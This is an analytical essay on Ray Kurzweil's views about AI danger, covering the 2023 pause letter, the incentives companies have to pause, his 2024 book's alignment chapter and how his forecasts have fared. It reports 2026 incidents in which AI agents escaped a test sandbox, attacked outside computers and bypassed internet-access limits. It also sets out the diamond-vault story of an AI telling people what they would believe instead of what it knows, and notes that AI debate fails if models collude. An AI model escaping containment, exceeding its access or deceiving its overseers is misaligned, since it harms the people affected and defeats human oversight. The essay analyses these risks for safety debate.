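None of these rules requires a pause. But if regulators can set a numerical threshold for when a company must test a model, they can also set one for when it must pause. The letter's vagueness was a drafting fault that one more sentence could have fixed.

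A fixed computation threshold becomes a worse measure over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the same amount of computation is about 1.7 times as effective after six months and about 23 times as effective after three years. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, did better than the original GPT-4 on several standard tests, and its developers trained it with a third of the computation that would have brought it under the EU presumption. A fixed threshold would therefore have been good enough for a six-month pause, but somebody would have had to keep lowering it during a pause of several years.

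### Whether those who pause fall behind

Kurzweil's objection about coordination is the best of his four reasons for not signing. The signers wanted every key developer to pause together, so he must have worried that some would refuse, or would agree and then cheat.

The Future of Life Institute replied that very few companies could train systems of this size, and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. It also argued that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable. It believed the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

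Whether such a commitment would work depends on what a company could gain by breaking it. Suppose a laboratory with one rival values the four possible outcomes as follows, where a higher number is better:

| | Rival pauses | Rival trains |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Laboratory trains | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, the laboratory does best by doing whatever its rival does. If *p* is the chance that the rival will pause, then pausing is worth 3*p* on average and training is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so the laboratory should pause if *p* is above one half. Inspections could bring about a pause just by making each side more confident that the other will pause. But if training while the rival pauses gives the laboratory a decisive lead, so that the 2 becomes a 4, it does better by training whatever the rival does. It will then pause only if somebody can penalize it for training.

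The institute's claim that nobody wins means that the number is low, but many people in the industry seem to believe that it is high. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column from the autumn of 2026, reports a common belief that the first laboratory to build a fully self-improving model will pull permanently ahead. The columnist doubts this, and expects the leader to gain a month or two before others follow. If so, a company would gain less from breaking a pause than many people in the industry think, but companies will act on what they believe they would gain.

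A pause is also more likely to hold when fewer companies have to keep it. If five laboratories each have an independent 90 percent chance of keeping their word, the chance that all five do is 59 percent. With fifty laboratories, it would be about half of one percent. This favours a pause on the largest training runs, which few companies can afford, over one on AI research generally.

The institute was probably right about how far behind the leading company might fall if it paused in 2023. No rival clearly matched GPT-4 until early 2024, about a year after its release, so OpenAI could have paused alone for six months and kept a lead. Google was already behind and would have fallen further. The institute's answer has become much weaker since then. According to Mint, Chinese models have consistently been only a few months behind the leading American ones. If American companies had paused for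 six months in 2026 and Chinese companies had not, the Americans would probably have lost their lead.

### What the companies did

No general pause followed the letter. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reported about two months later that nobody had put the moratorium into effect. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months after it.

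None of the leading companies paused. This fits Kurzweil's prediction that coordination would be hard, but it can't show whether a company that paused would have fallen far behind. The objection is also partly self-fulfilling. If every company refuses to pause because it expects the others to refuse, they will all be right, even if they all would have preferred a joint pause.

In 2026 two leading AI companies did stop some training without waiting for their rivals. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after finding that its own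 models had broken into outside organizations during tests. In September OpenAI stopped more of its training after another agent bypassed the limits on its internet access.

So competition does not make every pause impossible. A company will sometimes stop when it has lost control of its own systems, because it has its own reasons to fix the problem. But these pauses are a weak test of the kind the signers wanted in 2023. They were partial, and those of known length lasted only weeks, a delay that even a company with a lead of a month or two can accept. The companies also decided for themselves what to stop and when it was safe to resume.

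Some people inside the industry wanted more than this. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to pace development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* quotes him as saying that "building it too fast is reckless", and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He said he was not asking for a halt to training. His plan would give outside evaluators ongoing access to AI companies, much like employees have, so they could check safety practices and investigate incidents.

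Outside evaluators would help prevent the cheating that Kurzweil presumably had in mind, at least among companies that let them in. They would do little about a foreign government that kept them out. Trump rejected a slowdown for a similar reason. Business Today's *Trump calls data centre backlash a ‘hoax’* reports that he told Nvidia's chief executive in a call that America was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". If governments see it that way, promises would not be enough, and a pause would need a treaty with inspections and penalties. Kurzweil's objection is strong against a long pause by a single company or country. He did not argue that inspectors could not find training runs that occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, as he would need to for his objection to apply to a treaty.

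### What a pause would have cost

Kurzweil described the letter as a call to pause "research" on AI, which makes the pause sound more disruptive than it would have been. The signers wanted to pause only the training of the most powerful systems. Hospitals and laboratories could have kept using GPT-4, and developers could have kept building tools with it. Most scientific AI was also far too small for the pause to affect. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took thousands of times less computation to train than GPT-4 is estimated to have taken.

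Still, the pause would have had drawbacks. Large general models have since become useful in research. Mint reports that by autumn 2026 OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts with claimed solutions to 377 open questions in mathematics. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a six-month pause had delayed all such cures by six months, many patients would have died waiting for them.

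By the same calculation as for a year's delay in 2005, a six-month delay in 2023 would have led to the deaths of less than 0.4 percent of the people alive, so a pause that lowered the chance of extinction by 0.4 percentage points would have been worth it. The real delay would also have been shorter than six months, because the companies could have made up some of the lost time afterwards by using the chips made and the methods improved during the pause.

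But if the companies could catch up quickly, the pause would also have done less for safety. They might have resumed with a larger jump in capability than they would have made without a pause. The Future of Life Institute admitted that the rules and institutions it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" to create, and the signers did not explain what should happen after six months if the rules weren't ready.

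Extra time is probably most useful shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. Amodei proposes roughly this. 2023 may well have been too early, and I think that is a better reason for not signing than any of Kurzweil's four. However, anyone who gives this reason has to be willing to slow down later.

### The more tailored way

In his statement, Kurzweil did not describe the more tailored way, name any rule it would include or refer readers to a fuller account.

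Kurzweil's earlier writings suggest some possible measures, such as the defined missions and encrypted safeguards he proposed in 2014. But those guard mainly against misuse, and the signers also worried about losing control to machines that outnumber and outsmart people.

Narrower rules would probably be better than the pause the letter called for. Governments could forbid companies to release a model until outside testers had checked that it wouldn't help someone make a deadly virus. They could restrict only the training that makes AI better at designing its successors, or require a company to stop when a model fails a specified test. Rules like these wouldn't restrict most medical research.

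These measures would still involve restraint, since each would require a company to wait under certain conditions. Somebody also has to write the tests and decide what counts as passing, and the signers wanted the six months partly for that work. Kurzweil could fairly say that a short public statement is no place for a detailed policy. But his other objections would be more convincing if he had given an alternative, because readers can't compare the letter's drawbacks and risks with those of a plan he didn't describe.

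### Broad or fine-grained by his own standard

In 2005 Kurzweil rejected giving up whole fields but accepted "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums". The pause letter meets most of that description.

The proposed halt was temporary, though "at least" six months left room for an extension. It targeted one activity at a few companies and would have let the rest of the field carry on. It was not well defined, but a computation threshold would have fixed that. The institute cited the same precedent as Kurzweil, the biologists' halt before their 1975 conference at Asilomar, and argued that pausing had built trust and allowed biotechnology to advance faster afterwards.

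Kurzweil could point out that the biologists stopped particular kinds of experiment because of particular dangers, whereas a large language model has no single purpose. The same training run might produce a system that helps both doctors and terrorists, so nobody can stop the dangerous part and continue with the rest. In that sense, a pause on training is broader than the ban he supported on self-replicating nanobots.

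This is a reasonable argument for preferring controls on what people do with a finished model. It works less well if the danger is in the model itself, as with unfriendly AI, because then training creates the danger. On balance, a six-month halt to the largest training runs is much closer to the moratoriums he accepted than to the broad relinquishment he opposed. Under his own standard, he could have asked for a numerical threshold and a fixed end date, and then signed.

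### The extinction statement and the later calls

Kurzweil did sign another statement, published three weeks after his press release. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a single sentence calling the task of reducing extinction risk from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Statement on AI Risk* lists him as "Principal Researcher and AI Visionary, Google". The other signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bill McKibben, who had wanted to stop much more technology than Kurzweil did. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organizers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

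Signing the one-sentence statement is consistent with refusing to sign the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the statement as an attempt to establish a consensus about the risks, whereas the pause letter called for a specific policy within a set time. A person can agree that the danger is enormous and still think a particular remedy is bad.

However, governments have reduced the risk of nuclear war partly through treaties that limit weapons and allow inspections, despite a coordination problem at least as bad as the one Kurzweil saw in the pause. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the press release that AI would need "the same level of effort". Kurzweil's signature doesn't commit him to everything Hendrycks said, but endorsing the comparison with nuclear war makes it harder for him to treat the difficulty of coordination as decisive.

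In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than people. The prohibition would not be lifted before there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The public would also have to support the work. The Future of Life Institute soon reported almost 65,000 signatures. Russell, who signed both this call and the pause letter, denied that it was a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense", according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* (2025). He saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

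Kurzweil does not seem to have commented publicly on this call. Some of his 2023 objections would apply with more force. "Superintelligence" is even harder to measure than "more powerful than GPT-4", the prohibition has no end date, and it would need the agreement of every country able to build such a system. But it is more tailored in one respect, since it leaves developers free to build less powerful AI for medicine and energy. It would still hold back the superintelligence Kurzweil looks forward to until its builders could show that it was safe.

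His remarks from about that time suggest that he saw no need for the call. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), published twelve days before it, quotes him as saying that the threats of AI are real and "must be taken seriously, [and] I think we are doing that", and that people are "not doomed to fail" to control them. He said this before the 2026 incidents, which are evidence that the leading companies had not been taking some of the threats seriously enough.

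The proposals became more urgent after those incidents. In the autumn of 2026 Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems and asked the industry to change course. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Kurzweil appears to have made no public statement on these proposals, on Amodei's or on the employees' letter. In November Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quoted him on whether people should merge their brains with AI. He said that putting language into machines was a way of "expanding who we are", and that the technology "did not come from Mars". This is close to his 2005 argument that AI will be "us", but it does not show how fast he now thinks companies should build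 it.

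## The peril chapter of the 2024 book

*The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil's sequel to his 2005 book, came out on 25 June 2024, thirteen months after he explained why he had not signed the pause letter. TIME printed an essay adapted from the book the same day. The seventh chapter, "Peril", takes up 20 of the book's 292 pages. Kurzweil still expects the Singularity by 2045, but he warns in the introduction that if people fail to meet the challenges on the way there, "our very survival is in question".

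The chapter covers nuclear weapons as well as the three technologies from the 2005 book. According to the Cato Institute's review, the number of active warheads has fallen from 64,449 in 1986 to about 9,440, and Kurzweil hopes that AI will make command systems less likely to act on a false alarm. The parts on biology and nanotechnology mostly continue his earlier defence programme, including the immune system of "blue goo" nanobots.

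Kurzweil now expects scientists to respond to new viruses much faster. Researchers needed 31 days to sequence the SARS virus in 2003, and he wants a system that can sequence a new virus in about a day. In an interview with Science Friday, he said that Moderna had used AI to sort through several billion possibilities for its COVID vaccine in two days, with simulated trials in place of human ones. Moderna did settle on a design in about two days, but other scientists had already studied that kind of viral protein for years. Moderna then tested the vaccine in a trial with about 30,000 people, and American regulators authorized it eleven months after the design was ready, during which time the virus killed well over a million people.

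### Misuse and two kinds of misalignment

Bill Hibbard complained that the 2005 book contained no scenarios for AI going wrong. According to the Cato Institute's reviewer, the new chapter sorts such scenarios into misuse, outer misalignment and inner misalignment.

Misuse means that the AI works as its operators intend, but they intend harm. Shortform's *PDF Summary*, which follows the book rather loosely, mentions terrorists who use AI to engineer a pandemic and a government that turns AI-controlled drones on civilians. In outer misalignment, the programmers mean well but give the AI a goal that doesn't match what they want. For example, a medical AI might keep people out of hospital by turning the sick away. In inner misalignment, the goal is fine, but the AI learns the wrong way to pursue it.

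Shortform's example of inner misalignment is a system that is meant to recognize cancerous cells but instead learns to look for a mutation that often accompanies cancer. Suppose engineers train it on 1,000 cells, and all 500 cancerous ones have the mutation while none of the healthy ones do. Looking for the mutation then gives the right answer for every cell, so the engineers can't tell from the scores whether the system has learned to recognize cancer. They find out when the treatment destroys a patient's healthy cells that have the mutation.

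The classification is an improvement. The safeguards Kurzweil proposed in 2014 dealt mainly with misuse, but by 2024 he recognized that an AI can do great harm even when everyone using it is authorized and well-meaning.

### The alignment methods

In 2005 Kurzweil thought no purely technical strategy could protect people from hostile AI. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, Kurzweil (2024) tells readers to focus on making AI systems "safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing", and calls one technical project, "eliciting latent knowledge", promising. The project aims to make an AI report all the relevant information it has, rather than what it predicts people want to hear.

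The Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, set out the problem in 2021 with a story about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault:

1. The AI predicts what will happen in the vault, and people watch the diamond through a camera.
2. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI predicted this, so in some sense it knows that the diamond is gone, but the people still see a diamond.
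3. Engineers had trained the AI to answer the question "Is the diamond there?" by rewarding answers that people judged correct.
4. An AI that reports what it knows earns full reward whenever people judge correctly. So does an AI that reports what a person watching the camera would believe.
5. The two give different answers only when people are fooled, and in those cases the engineers would reward the wrong one.

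More training of the same kind therefore can't guarantee honesty, for the same reason more cells of the same kind wouldn't fix the cancer detector. The center didn't claim to have a general solution and offered prizes for ideas.

Shortform reports two more methods from the book. One is "imitative generalization", in which the AI has to express what it has learned as notes that people can read. People use the notes to judge unfamiliar cases, and the AI learns to copy their judgments. A doctor who read the cancer detector's notes might see that it was relying on the mutation, and correct it. The method fails if the AI's knowledge is too complicated for anyone to read.

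In the other method, AIs examine one another's reasoning and flag problems for a human judge. The judge doesn't have time to check every step of a 1,000-step argument, but a rival AI can point to the step it considers false, and the judge needs to check only that one. This works as long as a flaw is easier to expose than to hide. It fails if the AIs cooperate with each other, or if one can persuade the judge to accept a false step.

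By recommending this research, Kurzweil moved much closer to the view of Hibbard and Yudkowsky, who had wanted engineers to work on the machine's goals all along. But these methods were still research proposals in 2024, and he expected human-level AI in only five years.

### What Kurzweil concedes

Kurzweil admits that people "simply won't have the capacity to fully understand" most decisions of a superintelligent AI. He argues that if a Go program far better than any human explained its moves, even the world's best player couldn't entirely follow the explanation. He still praises the Asilomar principles, one of which is that an AI involved in judicial decisions should give an explanation that "a competent human authority" can audit. If he is right about Go, a superintelligence could not meet this condition in its hardest cases, and the principle would exclude it from those cases, though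 he doesn't draw that conclusion.

He also concedes that military powers have strong incentives to race for superintelligence, because it could win wars and bring enormous economic benefits. Such a race would make misuse more likely and increase "the chances that safety precautions around AI alignment could be neglected".

Yet he makes much of the case for an arms race himself. He asks whether readers would want their own side to observe a ban on lethal autonomous weapons if an enemy sent AI-controlled war machines against them, or would prefer to have even more intelligent machines. He considers this the main reason the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks such a ban, has made little headway. China endorsed the campaign in 2018 but later explained that it supported banning only the use of these weapons, not their development. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel have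 not taken a related pledge, according to the Cato Institute's reviewer. Kurzweil's question is a fair one for anyone who wants to disarm alone, but an arms race starts when both sides answer it as he expects. Later in the essay, he praises the Asilomar principle of avoiding an arms race.

Kurzweil also concedes a problem with human control of nuclear weapons, which a 2023 American declaration urged all countries to ensure. If people authorize an AI to stop an incoming nuclear attack, he asks, how much discretion should it have? An AI general enough to stop the attack could also launch one. The Cato Institute's reviewer complains that Kurzweil doesn't address the risk of an AI starting a nuclear war. The complaint is mostly fair, because Kurzweil comes close to addressing that risk here but leaves his own question open.

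Finally, he thinks it is "very difficult to usefully restrict development of any fundamental AI capability", because the idea of general intelligence is so broad. This is his old argument that nobody can separate the dangerous part of a technology from the rest, and it is still a weak objection to limiting the largest training runs. He is nevertheless pleased that governments have begun to act, and mentions the European Union's AI Act, a United Nations resolution and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries promised to prioritize safe AI. He expects early rules to contain mistakes, and thinks the key question is how quickly policymakers can learn from them.

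### Why he is "cautiously optimistic"

Kurzweil gives four main grounds for optimism. One is his 2005 argument about market acceptance, which he now calls "one hopeful argument". His own account of the arms race provides a good counterargument: the generals who buy a superintelligence will want it to beat other countries and may not wait for the safest version.

He puts more weight on better government and social institutions, which he calls the most important way to keep AI safe. He says people's ethical ideals have already greatly reduced violence, and that further progress in those ideals is the best way to avoid destructive conflict. This is sensible up to a point, but it is strange for him to rely on it, because his law of accelerating returns applies to information technology. He says computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months, but he doesn't claim that institutions improve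 at that rate. If AI improves exponentially and institutions improve slowly, people will be less and less able to govern AI.

Kurzweil's historical evidence is that nuclear war didn't happen. When he was growing up, most people around him thought it almost inevitable, and he credits humanity with the wisdom to refrain. The record shows that those people were wrong, but it is much weaker evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for the 79 years from 1945 to 2024 would still have been about 45 percent. At the same rate, the chance of a war in the next hundred years would be 63 percent.

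His last argument is that AI will improve people's defences as well as create threats. Since it will enhance intelligence "regardless of our values", he wants its powers "broadly distributed", so that the effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. This may well work for ordinary purposes, but wide access also helps the few people who want to cause a catastrophe. The same objection applies to his earlier argument about smartphones.

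The nuclear example also counts against broad distribution. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and governments have worked hard to keep the number small. Hardly anyone thinks the world would have been safer if every household had owned one. Kurzweil could reply that AI is different because it has so many peaceful uses. That is true, but the difference also makes the avoidance of nuclear war weaker evidence that people will manage AI.

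### Reviewers on politics and power

Several reviewers thought politics was the weakest part of the book. Honigmann (2024), in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, calls Kurzweil "a master of all sciences except politics". He quotes Kurzweil as saying that 3D-printed guns that scanners can't detect will require a "thoughtful re-evaluation of current regulations and policies". He also doubts that rich people will share the new abundance as readily as Kurzweil expects, and remarks that political systems have not been getting exponentially better at handling such problems.

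The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* calls him the leading spokesman for "AI messianism" and objects that he is rarely suspicious of governments or companies. In a combative interview in March 2024, the podcaster Joe Rogan pressed him on whether AI might lead to a surveillance state, and Kurzweil talked about imperfections in how phones are made. A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mostly shares Kurzweil's preference for letting people innovate without asking permission, but worries that he is naive and that governments will use AI to watch and censor their citizens. Hawkins's *The many and the singularity*, in the socialist Morning Star, complains of a "blithe dismissal of people as a passive mass".

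These reviewers disagree about a great deal, so their agreement on one gap is telling. Kurzweil now calls good institutions the most important safeguard, but he says little about what they should be or who would stop a government from abusing AI. He knew about that danger, since he had said in 2017 that a perfectly safe AI might serve a totalitarian government.

Kurzweil answered worries about AI more directly in an interview with the Guardian that June. He said that people have to monitor what AI is doing, but that simply opposing it isn't sensible because the benefits are so great. He also said that the major companies were putting more effort into safety than into new advances. This is very hard to believe. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI, and it disbanded the team a month before the interview.

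### What changed between the two books

Kurzweil kept the market argument and the claim that AI will be "us" almost word for word. The table compares the 2005 chapter with what he wrote in 2024.

| Topic | 2005 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Genetics, nanotechnology, strong AI | The same, plus nuclear weapons |
| How AI could go wrong | No worked-out scenarios | Misuse, outer misalignment, inner misalignment |
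| Technical safeguards | No purely technical strategy can work | Alignment research is promising |
| The market | Each small step needs "market acceptance" | Each step is "subject to market acceptance" |
| Why AI will share human values | It "will be us", inside human bodies and brains | "In an important sense" it will be us, as part of the economy |
| What society should do | Foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity | Improve institutions and advance ethical ideals |
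| Order of arrival | Nanobots in the brain, then strong AI | Human-level AI, then links to the brain |

The essay also leaves out two points Kurzweil made in 2005. He doesn't say that his advice sounds vague, though the new advice about institutions is no more specific. He also doesn't mention temporary moratoriums, although the public had by then spent a year arguing about one.

Kurzweil's argument about "us" changes subtly in the 2024 book. He had expected AI to share people's values because it would be inside them. His reason is now that AI is emerging from "a deeply integrated economic infrastructure", and that "We are already a human-machine civilization." This version is already true without brain implants, but it offers much less protection, since factories that poison rivers and companies that sell addictive drugs are also part of the economy.

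### The years before the merger

An even more important change is that Kurzweil now expects human-level AI to arrive before people merge with it. He predicts that an AI will pass the Turing test by 2029 and that people will connect the upper layers of their brains to the cloud during the 2030s. That would leave one to ten years in which human-level AI exists separately from people.

Kurzweil points out that a machine able to pass the Turing test would have to pretend to be less intelligent than it is, because solving every maths problem instantly would reveal that it wasn't human. He says its capabilities will "go far beyond the best humans in most fields". He also says that computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months. At that rate, it would double four and a half times over a gap of six years, so the same money would buy about 23 times as much computing power by the end. Improved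 methods would add to this.

Delaying AI wouldn't close the gap between superhuman AI and the merger, because Kurzweil expects people to need that AI to build the implants. Publishers Weekly, writing about *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quotes his prediction that "aided by superhuman AI, we will engineer brain–computer interfaces". Merging with AI therefore can't protect anyone from the first superhuman AI, which would be helping to design the implants even if it were unfriendly.

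Kurzweil has also undercut his 2005 argument for a slow takeoff, which compared AI to shoppers. That comparison does not fit a machine that outdoes the best humans in most fields. The New Republic quotes him as writing that taking humans out of AI development "will unlock stunning rates of progress".

Kurzweil could instead rely on his argument that no single AI can take over while many compete. That argument may turn out to be right, but it doesn't depend on humans merging with AI.

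In *We Are the Borg*, a review in The American Scholar, the science writer Sam Kean questions whether the merger will work at all. He uses an example from the book. When IBM's Watson computer played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, one clue asked for an elected body with 736 members from seven parties. Watson correctly chose the European Parliament, but its third guess was "universal suffrage", which Kurzweil cites to show how alien the machine's thinking was. Kean asks how people could connect their brains to something that works so differently without getting an incoherent jumble. The objection isn't decisive, because a link could pass words and images between a brain and a computer even if they work differently, but such a link would be closer to very fast communication than to a merger.

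If the merger worked, it would help people keep up with AI and perhaps understand decisions that no unaided person could. But Kurzweil expects that by the time people connect their brains to the cloud, the machine part of their minds will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. The brain would therefore supply less than 0.1 percent of the mind's total capacity from the start.

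Kurzweil sees that this is a problem for human control. He expects thinking to be "largely nonbiological" by the late 2030s, and asks where human decision-making will be then. He concludes that we should work on alignment rather than rely on the "unstable distinction between humans and AI". He is right, but this means the merger depends on alignment. If 99.9 percent of a person's thinking takes place in a machine, somebody has to make sure the machine has good goals, just as they would for a separate machine in a data centre.

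Someone will also own the machine that runs the cloud part of people's minds. The New Republic reports that Meta built a prototype that could tell with 97 percent accuracy which words people were thinking, and that Kurzweil expressed only disappointment when the company stopped the project. A company that ran the cloud part of its customers' minds could learn far more about them than Meta's prototype could, and might be able to change what they think.

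### Whether the merged person is still you

The philosopher Susan Schneider objects that the merger might kill the people it is supposed to improve, without their knowing it. Fortune quoted her in November 2026 as saying that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". If she is right, the merger would not protect people from extinction, because they would have replaced themselves one operation at a time.

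The new person would have the old one's memories and would sincerely report feeling the same, so nobody could settle the question by asking. Early users might recommend the procedure to everyone else even if none of the original people had survived it.

Kurzweil replies that identity lies in a pattern of information rather than in particular matter. According to Shortform, he compares a person to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one. The body constantly renews its cells and the person continues, so he thinks people would also survive the gradual replacement of their brains with artificial parts.

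That is a fairly good answer to someone who thinks a person needs a biological brain. It answers Schneider less well, because she worries about radical enhancement even if the microchips work perfectly. Replacing a ship's planks doesn't change its shape, but Kurzweil wants to make the mind thousands of times larger. He could point out that children also change enormously as they grow up and nobody thinks this kills them, but their minds don't grow by nearly that much or end up running mostly on a company's computers.

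Fortune printed a statement by Kurzweil beside Schneider's and identified him as an adviser to Subsense, which develops brain–computer interfaces. He said that people "expand how we think" and that this is "the definition of humans". By that definition, a merged person is human no matter how little of the original is left. But the definition doesn't answer Schneider's question, which is whether the person who agreed to the procedure is still alive afterwards.

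## How the forecasts behind the argument have fared

Nobody can yet test Kurzweil's forecast that humans will merge with AI, but the dates he set for many of his other forecasts have passed. Their timing matters because his defence programme works only if each defence is ready before the danger it has to stop. Even if he predicted nearly every invention correctly, people could be left unprotected if he got the order wrong.

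### His own score and other people's

Kurzweil often says that 86 percent of his predictions came true, but he did the scoring himself. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the book whose manuscript alarmed Bill Joy. He judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 percent. An earlier count, printed in IEEE Spectrum, covered 108 predictions and put 102 of them, or 94 percent, in those two groups.

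Most of the predictions Kurzweil calls "essentially correct" were behind schedule. For example, he predicted that a supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. The fastest machine in late 2010 reached about an eighth of that speed, and IBM planned to start running one that fast in 2012. Kurzweil replies that he made the predictions for decades rather than single years, and that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries.

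He says the same about his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, made in 2002, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In a film Kurzweil made, the computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033, so Kapor wins the money, but Kurzweil thinks his own vision would still be essentially correct. That is a fair reply to anyone who thought such a machine impossible, but it doesn't work for defences, because an immune system that arrived four years after the first nanobot attack would be too late to stop it.

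Kurzweil is also generous about what he counts as "correct". He had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry, and he counts this as correct partly because people carry iPods and phones in their pockets, citing a travel jacket with 18 pockets as one example. But he admitted to Fortune in 2017 that he had been wrong to expect self-driving cars by 2009.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, split the same predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers judged on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, from a volunteering website, judged them more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgments of 105 statements, and more than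 half of the judgments were outright "false".

| Who judged | Year forecast | Predictions | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2%, with 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Second group | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

These scores are also rough. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but local roads would still be mostly conventional. One grader marked the first half false and the second half true, so an easy guess earned as much credit as a hard one. But strangers will read a vague prediction less generously than its author does. Armstrong thought even 30 percent was much better than chance for predictions this specific. He called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

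The results for 2019 are the more relevant ones, since the defensive forecasts of 2005 also looked fifteen to twenty-five years ahead. In 2020, a reader commenting on Armstrong's results noted that Kurzweil had expected hardware and biology to change much more than they did, but that his forecasts about software were generally much better. Speech recognition and machine translation had come roughly as he described, some of it only just in time, while carbon nanotube computer chips were not close to arriving. If this one reader's impression is right, it is bad news for the defence programme, because the defences are mostly hardware and biology, while AI is mostly software.

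### The missing nanobots

In 2005 Kurzweil expected nanobots to end the danger from engineered viruses in the 2020s. As of late 2026, doctors have no nanobots that can hunt down viruses in a patient. Kurzweil has moved the date. According to a review in Nautilus, his 2024 book predicts that people will learn to place matter atom by atom in the 2030s and that medical nanobots will follow within a decade. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) that he still expected nanobots to enter the brain through its capillaries in the early 2030s.

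He has not moved the date for human-level AI, so nanobot medicine now comes after it.

Kurzweil's forecast that engineers would have to start on a nanotechnology immune system in the late 2010s has also failed. This has done no harm, because nobody has made a nanobot that can copy itself in the wild, and attackers would need the same technology as defenders. With viruses, though, slow progress in nanotechnology holds up only the defenders, because an attacker can use ordinary biology, which has kept improving, while Kurzweil's defence depends on machines that don't exist.

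Progress on his other biological defences has been mixed. American regulators approved the first drug based on RNA interference, his best candidate for a general antiviral, in 2018, for a rare inherited nerve disease. Most of the later ones act in the liver, which takes up the RNA most easily, and doctors still have none to use against a new virus in the lungs. Kurzweil also wanted random blood tests, but many cities instead began testing their sewage during the COVID-19 pandemic. This is cheap and covers nearly everyone, but it mainly finds germs that the testers are already looking for.

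### COVID-19 as a test

The COVID pandemic was the largest test so far of the biological defences, and Kurzweil thinks they succeeded. In a passage from his 2024 book, reproduced on Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*, he writes that vaccines used to take five to ten years to develop, and that the speed of the COVID vaccines' development "surely saved millions of lives". Research from Imperial College London supports his claim, estimating that the vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year of use.

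The table gives the dates for Moderna's vaccine, counting from 11 January 2020, when Chinese authorities released the virus's genetic sequence. The last row adds the trials and the American authorization.

| Step | Completed in 2020 | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the vaccine's sequence | 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first clinical batch | 7 February | 25 |
| Testing the batch and sending it to government scientists | 24 February | 17 |
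| Giving the first dose to a volunteer | 16 March | 21 |
| Completing the trials and winning authorization | 18 December | 277 |

Designing the vaccine took 2 of the 342 days. If an AI had designed it instantly, people would have got it two days sooner. The rest of the time went mostly on making doses, giving them to volunteers and waiting to see who fell ill. Computing power speeds up these steps much less, and they determine when a defence is ready.

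The episode does support one of Kurzweil's arguments. He had predicted that society would take a deadly threat far more seriously than computer viruses, and governments spent billions of dollars on vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. Regulators, who often took years to reach a decision, took months, as he had urged in 2005.

But the response was still too slow for millions of people. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic led to about 14.9 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Quarantine and face masks had helped to contain SARS, which spread mostly from people who were visibly ill. These measures only slowed COVID, whose virus is closely related but also spread from people who felt well.

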